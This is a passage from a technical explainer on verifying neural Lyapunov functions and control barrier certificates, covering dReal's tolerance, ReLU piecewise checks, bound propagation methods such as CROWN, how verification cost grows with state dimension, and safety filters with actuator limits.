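- "δ-satisfiable" means that a loosened formula, in which each inequality may miss by about δ, has a solution. dReal returns a state, but this state may satisfy the original conditions.

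The tolerance δ can therefore make the solver reject a good certificate, but not accept a bad one. A smaller δ reduces these false alarms but does not make a proof stronger. The solver's answers mean the same thing when the model is a trained network, as in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022), but a proof about the real plant then also needs a bound on the model's error.

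Chang and colleagues note that a spurious counterexample does not affect correctness, since it only adds a training sample. But it can keep the loop from ending. When the cart stands still against the wall, both h and v(4/b − 1) + h are zero for every b. The loosened formula therefore always has a solution, and dReal may return this state however long training continues. A margin in b confines the problem to very low speeds. With b = 3.9 and δ = 0.001, spurious counterexamples can occur only below about 0.08 m/s, but the certificate requires an extra 46 cm of distance at 12 m/s. The engineers can exclude those very low speeds from the solver's formula and check them by hand, since the algebra for the cart holds at every speed.

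The solver's task is NP-hard, so its running time can grow very quickly with the number of states and neurons. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, it still took less time than training. For the inverted pendulum, which has two state variables, training took 25.5 and the solver 0.6, presumably in seconds. For a two-link balancing robot, which has four, training took 6,000 and the solver 458. On this robot and a six-dimensional aircraft model, they relaxed the conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in dReal, so these two results are slightly weaker than proofs of the original conditions. Zhang and colleagues put dReal's practical limit at about three state dimensions or small networks.

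### The ball around the target

A Lyapunov function and its rate of change are both zero at the target, and close to it they are too small for a solver with a finite tolerance to determine their signs. For example, the unit mass has V' = −0.2x₁² − 2x₂², which equals −0.2r² when the mass is at rest at a distance r from the target. With δ = 10⁻⁴, dReal may report a violation anywhere within r = 0.022. With δ = 0.01, the value Chang and colleagues used in training, it may do so anywhere within r = 0.22. The condition ‖x‖² ≥ ε excludes such states from the formula.

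Excluding the ball weakens the theorem because V may rise inside it, so the system could circle the target forever or leave the ball again. One can still prove that the system ends up in a level set of V that contains the ball, provided this level set lies inside the certified set. Chang and colleagues consider disturbances inside the ball physically insignificant. But for the balancing robot they report an ε of 0.01, which by their formula gives the ball a radius of 0.1, and the whole domain has a radius of only 0.5.

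Linearisation can cover the excluded ball. Near the target, f(x) = Ax + g(x), where A is the matrix of first derivatives of f at the target and the remainder satisfies ‖g(x)‖ ≤ C‖x‖² for some constant C. If all eigenvalues of A have negative real parts, there is a positive definite matrix P₁ with AᵀP₁ + P₁A = −I. The function V = xᵀP₁x then changes at the rate

V' = −‖x‖² + 2xᵀP₁g(x) ≤ −‖x‖² + 2C‖P₁‖‖x‖³.

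The cubic term shrinks faster than the quadratic one, so V' is negative at every distance between zero and 1/(2C‖P₁‖), and proving this requires no solver or tolerance.

A network adds its own curvature near the target, and Bechihi and Kapnopoulos choose the quadratic term to cancel it. Their candidate is

V(x) = (φ(x) − φ(0))² + xᵀPx,

where φ is a network with one hidden layer and tanh activations. For small x, φ(x) − φ(0) is close to cᵀx for a vector c that depends on the weights, so the network contributes about xᵀccᵀx. They set P = aP₁ − ccᵀ, with the number a large enough to keep P positive definite. The quadratic parts then add up to a·xᵀP₁x, and V' equals −a‖x‖² plus terms of third order and higher. Bounds on the weights and on f give a radius within which V' is certainly negative, and dReal checks the rest. In the experiments dReal started at a radius of 10⁻⁴. The two proofs join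 up only if the computed radius is at least that large, and the paper does not give its value.

A system cannot converge to its target under a disturbance that never dies out. Wei and colleagues therefore prove only that the system ends up near the target and stays there, and they exclude a ball of chosen radius μ around the target from the decrease condition. For their pendulum, μ is 0.3, or 17 degrees if the whole deviation is in the angle. They also prove that a level set inside the domain contains this ball, since otherwise the system could pass through the ball and leave the domain.

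### Candidates that are easier to prove

The engineers can make the solver's check easier before training begins. Small networks give short formulas, which is why Chang and colleagues used two-layer networks and Bechihi and Kapnopoulos used a single hidden layer of 512 neurons, on systems with only two state variables. The activation function also matters, because V' contains the gradient of V. Chang and colleagues ruled out rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z), because a ReLU network has kinks where the gradient jumps. A tanh network has a gradient everywhere.

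A quadratic term can make one of the two Lyapunov checks unnecessary. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos add xᵀPx, which is positive away from the target, to the squared network output, which is never negative. V is therefore positive away from the target for any weights, and the solver only has to check that V decreases. They report that the verified region was close to the true one for the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system.

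Wei and colleagues instead limit how steep the network can be by making it γ-Lipschitz, which means its output changes by at most γ times the distance between inputs. They build it from layers that cannot increase distances, together with a fixed scaling factor, so the limit holds throughout training. A Lyapunov function V remains valid when multiplied by a positive constant, so the limit does not by itself rule out any Lyapunov function with a bounded slope.

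The limit lets a checker bound V over a whole region from its value at one state. If γ = 1 and V = 0.02 at the centre of a box whose corners are 0.01 away, then V is at least 0.01 throughout the box. The fixed slope limit also gives a bound on the curvature of V, and this bound grows only linearly with the number of layers. If a checker computes the exact gradient at the centre of a box, the curvature bound leaves an uncertainty proportional to the square of the box's size. This matters most in high dimensions. With n state variables and a tolerance δ, the worst-case number of boxes grows as (1/δ)ⁿ with the slope limit alone but as (1/δ)^(n/2) with the curvature bound. For n = 8, making the tolerance ten times smaller multiplies this number by 100 million with the slope limit alone and by 10,000 with the curvature bound.

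Wei and colleagues report these times for proving the decrease condition on one graphics card, averaged over four training runs:

| System | State dimension | Network with 2 layers | Network with 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.7 s | 0.6 s |
| Unicycle following a path | 2 | 1.9 s | 1.9 s |
| Third-order system | 3 | 1.3 s | 1.7 s |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | 13 s | 78 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 8.4 min | not reported |
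| Robot arm | 8 | 9.5 h | not reported |

dReal did not finish the cart with a pole in four hours. Depth costs little in two or three dimensions, but going from six dimensions to eight multiplies the time by almost 70. Halving the Lipschitz limit for the robot arm cut the time to 5.1 hours. Wei and colleagues warn against reading much into such savings, because a flatter V also has smaller values, and the same absolute tolerance is then a coarser test.

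Their tolerance also works differently from dReal's. Their program reports success either when it has proved the condition outright or when its upper and lower bounds on the worst value are within δ of each other and the upper bound is not negative. In the second case, the true worst value could be as low as −δ, which is harmless for the decrease condition wherever the required rate ω(x) exceeds δ. A reviewer should check which case a proof relies on.

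### ReLU networks, piece by piece

Kinks make ReLU networks awkward for dReal, but the networks are also piecewise linear, which is useful. At any given state, each neuron is either on and passes its input through, or off and outputs zero. As long as this activation pattern stays the same, the network is a linear function of the state. A ReLU barrier function therefore consists of flat pieces joined at kinks, and its gradient is constant on each piece.

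Three neurons are enough for the approaching cart. Let R(z) = max(0, z) and

B = d − R(v) − R(v − 4) − R(v − 8).

Three neurons could have eight activation patterns, but only four occur. With full braking and the worst disturbance, the cart slows down at 4 m/s², and B changes at the following rates:

| Speed v (m/s) | B on this piece | Rate of change of B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | d | −v, for any action |
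| 0 to 4 | d − v | 4 − v |
| 4 to 8 | d − 2v + 4 | 8 − v |
| 8 to 12 | d − 3v + 12 | 12 − v |

Each piece's rate is nonnegative throughout that piece, so four lines of arithmetic replace a search over infinitely many states. The flat pieces fit the true stopping distance loosely, so at 12 m/s this B requires 24 m when 18 m would be enough. More neurons would give a closer fit but create more pieces to check.

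To prove that the system cannot leave the certified set, a program only has to check the pieces that the boundary B = 0 crosses. To find these pieces, Zhang and colleagues search along the line between a state with B > 0 and one with B < 0 until they reach a piece that contains part of the boundary. They then switch one neuron at a time on or off, solving a linear program each time to determine whether the neighbouring piece also touches the boundary. They repeat this from each new piece until they have found every piece along that connected stretch of the boundary.

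On each piece, the program checks that the boundary lies inside the safe set and that some allowed action keeps B from falling. It tries fast sufficient tests first, then solves the full nonlinear problem only for the pieces that fail them, using dReal if necessary.

The places where pieces meet, which Zhang and colleagues call hinges, need a separate check. A state on a hinge belongs to several pieces with different gradients. One piece may require u ≥ 1 and its neighbour u ≤ −1, so each passes on its own but no action satisfies both. At a hinge, some allowed action must move the state into one of the adjoining pieces, or along its edge, without lowering B there. Full braking meets this condition at every kink in the cart's B. At v = 4, for example, it takes the cart into the piece below, where the rate 4 − v is zero or more.

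Checking only the states where B = 0 proves that the certified set is control invariant, but it doesn't prove that the filter will always have a usable action inside the set. There the filter enforces B' ≥ −α(B) for one particular α, so each state needs an available action that satisfies this inequality. The rates in the table cover the whole set for the cart's B, but for a trained network the engineers have to check the interior separately.

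The running time depends mainly on how many pieces the boundary crosses. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a third term to the loss, which clusters training samples near the boundary and penalises differences between the activation patterns within each cluster. A steep sigmoid replaces the on–off switch so that gradient descent can use the term. For a six-dimensional spacecraft model and a network of four layers with eight neurons each, the term cut the number of boundary pieces from more than 6,200 to 627 without shrinking the certified set. In a three-dimensional obstacle-avoidance task with the same network shape, the number fell from 40 to 13, but the certified set lost about 6% of its coverage.

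The verification times below are for one network per system. The earlier exact method also works piece by piece, but without the new search or the low-compute tests.

| System | State dimension | Layers × neurons | Boundary pieces | SEEV | Earlier exact method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 2 | 2 × 512 | 15 | 3.3 s | 631 s |
| Obstacle avoidance | 3 | 1 × 128 | 5,778 | 20.6 s | 207 s |
| hi-ord8 | 8 | 4 × 16 | 3,984 | 22.4 s | over 3 h |

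The largest spacecraft network took about a minute to verify, while dReal finished none of the three cases in the table within three hours. A network with 512 neurons per layer was the fastest to verify because its boundary crosses only 15 pieces. The eight-dimensional result is less impressive than it looks because hi-ord8 is a linear system with no control input. Darboux has no control input either, so only the obstacle avoidance and spacecraft cases involved testing whether a suitable action exists.

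*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) has since removed the hinge check for systems without a free input. Ren and colleagues prove that the certified set is invariant exactly when B does not decrease along the motion on any piece that the boundary crosses or touches along a full face. With a fixed controller, the state can move in only one direction at each point, so no conflict between actions arises where pieces meet. The number of hinges can grow exponentially with the number of pieces, and Ren and colleagues identify checking them as the most computationally demanding step of the earlier exact condition.

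Because the condition is necessary as well as sufficient, any violation proves that the certificate is wrong and gives the training loop a genuine counterexample. Earlier methods for ReLU barriers relied on conditions that were only sufficient, or on a convention for the gradient at the kinks, so a failed check could mean either a bad certificate or a test that was too strict. The result does not carry over to control barrier functions, where the filter chooses the action and two neighbouring pieces can still require opposite actions.

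## Checking larger networks with bound propagation

dReal reasons about the exact formula of a network, and its running time climbs steeply as the formula grows. Checking a ReLU network piece by piece is exact too, but *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) found that the number of pieces grows with both the network and the state dimension. Bound propagation gives up exactness to gain speed. It takes a region of states, computes a lower and an upper bound on the certificate's condition over the whole region, and compares them with zero. The bounds may be loose, but a correct program never produces a wrong one. A lower bound of zero or more therefore proves the condition at every state in the region.

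### Bounds through one layer

Each layer of a network forms weighted sums of its inputs and passes each sum through an activation function. The sums are linear and cause no trouble. The activation function bends, so the method traps it between two straight lines over the range of inputs that the region can produce. For a ReLU, R(y) = max(0, y), whose input lies between l < 0 and m > 0, the lines are

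0 ≤ R(y) ≤ m(y − l)/(m − l).

If the range lies entirely on one side of zero, the ReLU is already a straight line there.

To bound the next layer's sum from below, the program uses the lower line for inputs with positive weights and the upper line for inputs with negative weights. Repeating this up to the output gives two linear functions of the state, one below B and one above it throughout the region. A linear function on a box is lowest at a corner, which the program finds from the signs of the coefficients, just as it finds the best action.

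The function B(x) = 1 − |x| is a network with two neurons, since |x| = R(x) + R(−x), where R(z) = max(0, z). On the interval from −1 to 1, each neuron outputs at most 1. Interval arithmetic subtracts both maxima from 1 and gives B ≥ −1, even though the two neurons never output 1 at the same x. Bound propagation can instead bound each neuron from above by a line, (x + 1)/2 for R(x) and (1 − x)/2 for R(−x). The lines add up to 1 because x cancels, so B ≥ 0, which is the true minimum.

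A tanh activation needs different lines. For positive inputs the curve is concave, so a chord lies below it and a tangent above it. For negative inputs the chord lies above and the tangent below. If the range contains zero, a safe lower line starts at the left end of the curve and uses the smaller of the slopes at the two ends, because tanh is nowhere flatter than that within the range. The first version of Vertovec and colleagues' paper, from November 2025, uses the slope at the left end instead, which does not always give a lower bound. For inputs between −0.1 and 1, that line reaches 0.99 at the right end, where tanh is only 0.76. Their released code may use a different formula, but a reviewer should check, because one wrong line can invalidate the whole proof.

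### Bounds on the gradient

The barrier condition contains ∇B(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u), so bounds on B alone are not enough. By the chain rule, the gradient of a network with L layers is a product of matrices,

∇B = W_L · D_(L−1)W_(L−1) · … · D₁W₁,

where Wᵢ holds the weights of layer i and the diagonal matrix Dᵢ holds the slopes of its activation functions. These slopes change with the state, so the program traps them between straight lines as well. But multiplying the layers together multiplies uncertain quantities, and the product of two linear functions is not linear.

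McCormick relaxation replaces such a product with linear bounds. Suppose a lies between a₁ and a₂, and b between b₁ and b₂. Neither a − a₁ nor b − b₁ can be negative, so their product is at least zero, and expanding it gives

ab ≥ a₁b + b₁a − a₁b₁.

The same argument with a₂ − a and b₂ − b gives ab ≥ a₂b + b₂a − a₂b₂. Any weighted average of the two bounds is also valid, and Vertovec and colleagues always use the plain average. They start at the output layer and work backwards, relaxing one product at a time, until they have linear bounds on every component of ∇B.

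The dynamics need linear bounds too. Around a point c in the region,

f(x) = f(c) + ∇f(c)(x − c) + r,

which is a first-order Taylor expansion with remainder r. If M bounds the second derivative over the region, each component of r is at most ½M‖x − c‖² in size. For sin θ, M is at most 1, so the error within 0.2 radians of c is at most 0.02, and within 0.1 radians at most 0.005. The program keeps this error as part of the bounds, which is why the linear model does not weaken the proof. McCormick relaxation then handles the products of ∇B with f and g.

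Linear bounds are worth this effort because terms can cancel. Suppose the condition contains x² − 2x for x between 1 and 2, where x² comes from multiplying a gradient x by a rate x. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 1 − 4 = −3. The first McCormick bound replaces x² with 2x − 1, so the 2x cancels and the lower bound is −1, the true minimum. Averaging the two McCormick bounds equally gives −1.5, so tuning the weights in the average can help, though it takes some extra computation.

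### Proved, refuted or undecided

A region passes if the lower bound on the condition is at least zero everywhere in it. It also passes if the upper bound on B is negative throughout, since the condition applies only inside the certified set, where B ≥ 0. Regions of unsafe states must pass in this second way. If the upper bound on the condition is negative at some state that is certain to have B ≥ 0, that state refutes the certificate. Otherwise the bounds are too loose to decide, and the program splits the region and checks the parts, a procedure called branch and bound.

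Take B(x) = 1 − |x| with

x' = x + u, −2 ≤ u ≤ 2, α(B) = B.

The certified set is the interval from −1 to 1, and the uncontrolled term pushes the state away from zero. If p is the gradient of B, the best action contributes 2|p|, so the condition is

px + 2|p| + B(x) ≥ 0.

Over the whole interval, the program bounds p only between −1 and 1. The term px can then be as low as −1, while 2|p| and B can each be as low as 0. The lower bound is −1 and the upper bound is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so the region is undecided. The lower bound on the best action's contribution, 2|p|, is 0 rather than 2, even though |p| equals 1 at both ends of p's range, because the bounds allow p to be 0, in which case no action has any effect on B.

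If we split the interval at zero, p is −1 on the right half, so px is at least −1, the best action contributes exactly 2, and B is at least 0. This gives a lower bound of +1. By symmetry, the bound is also +1 on the left half, so the condition holds on both halves.

The kink at x = 0 still needs its own check, like any hinge of a ReLU barrier, because the proofs for the two halves use opposite actions. At x = 0, B equals 1, so the right-hand gradient requires −u + 1 ≥ 0 and the left-hand gradient requires u + 1 ≥ 0. Every u from −1 to 1 satisfies both, and u = 0 keeps the state where it is.

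A program can cover the kink by adding a region around it, such as −0.25 to 0.25. With p anywhere between −1 and 1, px is at least −0.25 and B is at least 0.75, so the lower bound is 0.5. This bound is sufficient at the kink because, for a fixed x, the expression p(x + u) + B(x) is linear in p and in u. By the minimax theorem, if every p in the range has an action that works, a single action works for all of them. A tanh network has no kinks, so it doesn't need this step.

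Weaker actuators show how a refutation comes about. If u can reach only ±0.5, the state x = 1 moves outward at 0.5 or more whatever the controller does. Starting from the right half, and using intervals only, the program finds:

| Region of x | Lower bound | Upper bound | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | Undecided, split |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Proved |
| 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Undecided, split |
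| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | Proved |
| 0.75 to 1 | −0.5 | 0 | Undecided, split |
| 0.75 to 0.875 | −0.25 | 0 | Undecided |
| 0.875 to 1 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Refuted |

Linear bounds would have refuted the candidate without any split, because on this half the condition is exactly 1.5 − 2x ≥ 0. A refutation applies to B together with the chosen α. A steeper α would make the condition hold at any state strictly inside the certified set, but B is zero at x = 1, so α(B) is zero for every α and changing α cannot fix the violation there.

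A refutation here always comes with a real counterexample, whereas dReal's "δ-satisfiable" can mean either a real violation or a near miss. Near misses end up among the undecided regions, and if the program runs out of time with any of these left, it has neither proved nor refuted the certificate.

### Six benchmarks on an old graphics card

Vertovec and colleagues tested their method on six systems in a paper that appeared at the Learning for Dynamics and Control conference in June 2026. The method divides the domain into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three, and splits any undecided simplex across its longest edge. They processed the simplices in batches on a GTX 1060 graphics card with 6 GB of memory, in a desktop computer with an Intel i7-6700K processor. They used tanh activations in all networks and set α(B) = B.

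Darboux is a polynomial system for which earlier work using one standard polynomial method found no barrier of degree below 6. Barrier 2 contains an exponential and a squared sine, and Barrier 3 has a disc and an L-shaped region as obstacles. Barrier 4 is a drone that flies past an obstacle at constant speed under a fixed steering law. Only the last two systems in the table have control inputs still to be chosen, two in 2D-Control and one in Cart-Pole.

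| Benchmark | State dimension | Neurons per hidden layer | Regions examined | Bound propagation | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier 2 | 2 | 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.66 s | 635 s |
| Barrier 3 | 2 | 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.83 s | 1,820 s |
| Barrier 4 | 3 | 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25.4 s | Timed out |
| Darboux | 2 | 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | Timed out |
| 2D-Control | 2 | 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.86 s | No result given |
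| Cart-Pole | 4 | 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | No result given |

Bound propagation proved the condition on the whole domain in all six cases. On the two systems that dReal finished, it was more than 300 times faster on identical networks, taking seconds rather than half an hour. Part of the speedup comes from the graphics card, which dReal does not use, though the card was an old one.

Verification takes longer with larger networks because each region takes longer to process, and in higher dimensions because there are more regions to process. The Darboux network has about 15 times as many weights as the Barrier 2 network, and the program processed about one-fourteenth as many regions per second. Cart-Pole has one of the small networks and had the fastest rate of the six, about 1,400 regions per second, but it took by far the longest because it needed 3 million regions.

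SEEV, the piece-by-piece method of Zhang and colleagues, can be faster than bound propagation. On Darboux, it needed 3.3 seconds for a larger ReLU network, though it checks only the boundary of the certified set. Vertovec and colleagues consider a direct comparison with ReLU methods meaningless because their own networks use tanh. They chose tanh because it consistently gave the largest certified sets, and on Darboux they report a larger set than earlier ReLU work found.

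The proofs also do not rule out the state leaving the domain, as with the braking cart's top speed. In Cart-Pole, the safe set limits only the cart's position, to ±2 m. The formula does not require B to be negative at the domain's limits on the cart's speed, the pole's angle (±30 degrees) or the pole's angular speed.

### Simpler gradient bounds along the boundary

*Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses ReLU networks, whose gradients are easier to bound. The slope of a ReLU is either 0 or 1, so each component of ∇B lies between two constants over a given box.

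Their example is a mass with position x₁ between −0.1 and 0, velocity x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1, and a two-neuron barrier. With the sign reversed so that safe states have B ≥ 0, it is

B = 0.05 − R(√2x₁ + x₂) − R(√2x₁ − x₂).

The first component of ∇B lies between −√2 and 0, and the second between −1 and 1. Treating the neurons separately would give a lower bound of −2√2 for the first component, but both neurons can be on only if x₁ is positive, and no point in this box has positive x₁. Multiplying constant bounds on ∇B by linear bounds on the dynamics is much simpler than multiplying two sets of linear bounds. However, a box containing a kink keeps its wide gradient range until a split separates the two sides of the kink.

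Hu and colleagues check only boxes that cover the boundary B = 0, and they call the share of these boxes that pass the verified rate. They report a rate 20% higher than that of methods based on interval arithmetic, in less total time. *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) presents one such method, which runs branch and bound inside the training loop, and tests it on an inverted pendulum and on navigation in a plane.

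*Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to tanh networks with a method called LightCROWN. The slope of tanh is 1 − tanh², which peaks at zero and falls off on both sides. Its largest value over a range is therefore 1 if the range contains zero, and its smallest value is always at the end farther from zero. LightCROWN uses these exact values where the general method, CROWN, uses straight-line bounds. The following results are for networks trained on deliberately perturbed states.

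| System | State dimension | CROWN, α = 0 | LightCROWN, α = 0 | LightCROWN, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 99.2%, 28 s | 99.3%, 27 s | 99.2%, 38 s |
| Dubins car | 3 | 75.6%, 96 s | 90.5%, 80 s | 80.4%, 99 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 37.5%, 1,503 s | 92.8%, 903 s | 44.7%, 1,168 s |

None of these rates is 100%, so none of the networks in the table has a complete proof. The quadrotor's barrier has a single hidden layer of 8 neurons, which suggests that the obstacle is the six state variables rather than the network's size. A larger α lowers the rate because each box extends a little beyond the certified set, where B is negative and the condition requires it to rise faster for larger α.

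LightCROWN labels a box "unsafe" when the box reaches its limit on splits, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues treat such boxes as violations. "Undecided" would be the correct label, because the calculation shows only that the bounds remained too loose. The researchers suggest passing the difficult boxes to an exact solver, which could distinguish real violations from loose bounds.

They also claim that LightCROWN's gradient bounds are never looser than CROWN's. But for the Dubins car with ordinary training and α = 0.1, LightCROWN verified 47.9% of the boxes and CROWN verified 50.5%. They attribute this to how the bounds are distributed around zero. However, if LightCROWN's bound on the whole condition were at least as tight on every box, it would verify every box that CROWN verifies, so tighter gradient bounds do not always make that bound tighter.

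A more serious gap is that the method can miss parts of the boundary. It lays a grid over the domain and keeps only the cells where B has different signs at different corners, but the boundary can also pass through a cell whose corners all have the same sign. For example, if B = 1 − |x| and a cell runs from −2 to 2, B is −1 at both ends, yet both boundary points lie inside. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues assume that B is approximately monotonic within each cell. That is plausible for the pendulum, with 600 cells per axis, but much less so for the quadrotor, with 6. Bounding B over each cell, and discarding the cell only if the bounds exclude zero, would remove the need for this assumption.

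### Lyapunov functions and alpha-beta-CROWN

The methods described so far are built for barrier conditions, whereas alpha-beta-CROWN is a general verifier that accepts any function made of supported elementary operations. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how to use it for control. Engineers write the controller, the dynamics and the certificate as one function, and the verifier checks whether its output has the right sign everywhere in a box of inputs. It returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". A graphics card can process tens of thousands of regions at once.

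Much of this work uses discrete time, where a Lyapunov function V must be lower at the next state than at the current one. This condition doesn't involve the gradient of V, so ordinary bounds on a network's output are enough. The continuous-time condition does involve the gradient, which the verifier can also bound.

In one of their examples, Li and colleagues check

V(next) − V(now) + 0.1V(now) < 0.000001.

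The small number on the right is a tolerance for states near the target. The inequality can be rearranged as V(next) < 0.9V(now) + 0.000001, so V must shrink towards 0.00001 or less as long as the system stays in the verified domain.

*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) describes a procedure for finding the largest certified level set V < ρ. For each box, the verifier computes lower bounds on the decrease of V and on V − ρ. The box passes if either bound is at least zero, because then either V falls as required or the box lies outside the level set. The verifier splits undecided boxes, preferably at the target, where the decrease is smallest and the bounds have to be tightest. If a level passes, all lower levels pass too, so bisection over ρ finds the largest one. Ten runs narrow the search interval by a factor of about 1,000.

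The planar quadrotor controllers from that work are now a standard test for verifiers. According to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), one of the two models reads the state directly, and the other estimates it from measurements with a second network. For the second, the verifier must cover both the true state and the estimate, which adds dimensions. The competition uses random parts of the original region, scaled so that the problems suit the time limit. In six dimensions, halving every side leaves 1/64 of the volume, so solving a competition problem can be far easier than certifying the whole region.

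Training can also make networks easier to verify. Shi, Li and Hsieh (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, put the verifier's bounds into the training loss, so gradient descent favours networks for which those bounds are tight. During training they also split regions that are hard to verify and reuse the resulting partition for the final proof. On the quadrotor with state estimation, verification took less than an eleventh of the time the best earlier method needed, and the certified region was 164 times larger. The earlier method trained on counterexamples, which show where a candidate fails but not where it is merely hard to verify.

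### The cost of each extra dimension

A region must be small enough for its bounds to settle whether the condition holds. If this takes k pieces along each axis, a uniform grid in n dimensions has kⁿ cells. Branch and bound uses fewer cells by leaving regions large where the condition holds easily. Vertovec and colleagues found that their mesh stayed coarse in such places and became fine where B or the condition's value was close to zero.

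In their results, the number of regions still grows exponentially with the dimension n. The n-th root of that number is the number of cells per axis in a uniform grid with the same total number of cells. For the five benchmarks whose widest layers have 64 neurons, it is between 38 and 68 in two dimensions, 29 in three and 42 in four. The resolution per axis hardly changes, so the number of axes determines the number of regions.

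At 40 cells per axis, a six-dimensional system would need about 4 billion regions and an eight-dimensional one about 6.6 trillion. At Cart-Pole's rate, checking the first would take 34 days and the second almost 150 years. Hardware 50 times faster would cut these times to 16 hours and 3 years. This extrapolation is crude because the systems differ in more than dimension. Still, each new state variable multiplies the work by about 40, so faster hardware adds few dimensions.

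Larger margins reduce the number of regions more as the dimension grows. If Taylor remainders dominate the error, it shrinks with the square of a region's width, as in the curvature bound of Wei and colleagues, so four times the margin means 16 times fewer regions in four dimensions and 64 times fewer in six. The number of regions also depends on how a program splits them. Cutting a region across its longest edge makes two parts, whereas LightCROWN halves every side and makes 2ⁿ parts in n dimensions, or 64 for the quadrotor, even if only one coordinate makes the bound loose.

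As of October 2026, these methods had been demonstrated on systems with up to around six to eight state variables. Vertovec and colleagues give a complete proof for a tanh barrier with a free action in four dimensions, and SEEV provides one for a ReLU barrier on a six-dimensional spacecraft model. For Lyapunov functions, Wei and colleagues reached eight dimensions with slope-limited networks. A quadrotor that flies freely in three dimensions has 12 state variables, and a seven-joint arm has 14. Engineers who want a complete proof for such machines therefore need a simpler model or a certificate that they can verify in parts.

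## Running the certificate as a filter, and what it costs

A certificate can take hours to prove, but the filter that uses it is a few lines of code. At every control step, the filter reads the state x and the controller's proposed action p and does three things.

1. It computes f(x) and g(x) from the model, and B(x) and ∇B(x) from the network.
2. It forms the vector a = ∇B(x)·g(x), which has one entry per actuator, and the number b = −∇B(x)·f(x) − α(B(x)). The barrier condition is then a·u ≥ b.
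3. If a·p ≥ b, it outputs p. Otherwise, it outputs the nearest action that satisfies the condition.

If nothing else restricts u, the nearest action has a closed form. Adding t times a to p raises a·p by t‖a‖², and no other direction raises it faster over the same distance. The shortfall is b − a·p, so the answer is

u = p + a · max(0, b − a·p) / ‖a‖².

*Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) proves the same formula for a learned Lyapunov function V, with the condition V' ≤ −αV. The formula does not include actuator limits. It also divides by ‖a‖², so a program has to handle a = 0 separately. In that case, the action has no influence on B at that moment, so every action passes if b ≤ 0 and none passes if b > 0.

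For the cart at d = 20 m and v = 10 m/s, with α(h) = h and no disturbance, h = 20 − 100/8 = 7.5 and the gradient of h is (1, −2.5). With no action, (d, v) changes at the rate f = (−10, 0), so ∇h·f = −10 and b = 10 − 7.5 = 2.5. The action directly changes only the speed, so a = −2.5. The condition is therefore −2.5u ≥ 2.5, or u ≤ −1 m/s².

If the controller proposes +2, a·p is −5 and the shortfall is 7.5. Dividing the shortfall by ‖a‖² = 6.25 gives 1.2, so the filter outputs 2 + 1.2 × (−2.5) = −1. This replaces an acceleration of 2 m/s² with gentle braking at 1 m/s². Adding the margin for a slope of up to 1 m/s² raises b to 5 and changes the output to −2 m/s².

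### Actuator limits and several barriers

Limits are easy to add for the cart because its action is a single number, the acceleration. At 20 m and 10 m/s, the filter allows accelerations from −5 to −1 m/s² and moves the proposed acceleration to the nearest value in that range. More barriers only add more bounds on the acceleration.

With several actuators, clipping the closed-form solution to their limits can violate the condition. Suppose the cart's front brake can contribute up to 3 m/s² and its rear brake up to 2 m/s². At 9 m and 8 m/s, the filter with the slope margin requires 4.5 m/s² in total. If the controller proposes coasting, the closed form assigns 2.25 m/s² to each brake. The rear brake delivers only 2 m/s², so the cart slows at 4.25 m/s², which is too little, even though the brakes could provide 5 m/s² together.

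The remedy is to fix the rear brake at its limit and recompute the front brake's share, which gives 2.5 m/s². Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026), in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, prove that this procedure finds the exact nearest action, provided there is a single barrier condition and each actuator has its own lower and upper limit. For n actuators it takes at most n passes, because each pass either finishes or fixes at least one more actuator, and a fixed actuator never has to leave its limit, since later passes would only push it further past that limit.

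The bound of n passes assumes that the proposed action respects the limits. If the action exceeds them, the program can follow the exact solution through at most 2n points where an actuator reaches or leaves a limit. Clipping the proposed action first would be simpler, but it can distribute the correction differently and miss the nearest safe action.

Before any of this, the program can test whether a safe action exists. It sets every actuator to the limit that raises a·u most, just as the offline verifier picks the best corner, and compares the result with b. The offline proof rules out a failure of this test at every state that lies in both the certified set and the verified domain. Rounding aside, a failure therefore means that the state, the model or the limits no longer match the proof's assumptions. The filter must still output an action, so *Extracting exact Lie derivatives without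 backpropagation* (Kamaldar, 2026) uses the one that comes closest to satisfying the condition, which is full braking for an approaching cart.

Autenrieb and colleagues also allow for limits on how fast an actuator's output can change. Suppose the cart's acceleration can change by at most 2 m/s² in a control step of 0.1 s, and an operator switches the filter on while the cart is accelerating at 2 m/s². At 20 m and 10 m/s the filter requires an acceleration of −1 m/s², but the acceleration can only drop to 0 in one step. The test fails even though h is 7.5, because the certificate was proved for a cart that can brake fully at once. To cover the delay, the engineers would have to make the acceleration a state variable and prove a new certificate.

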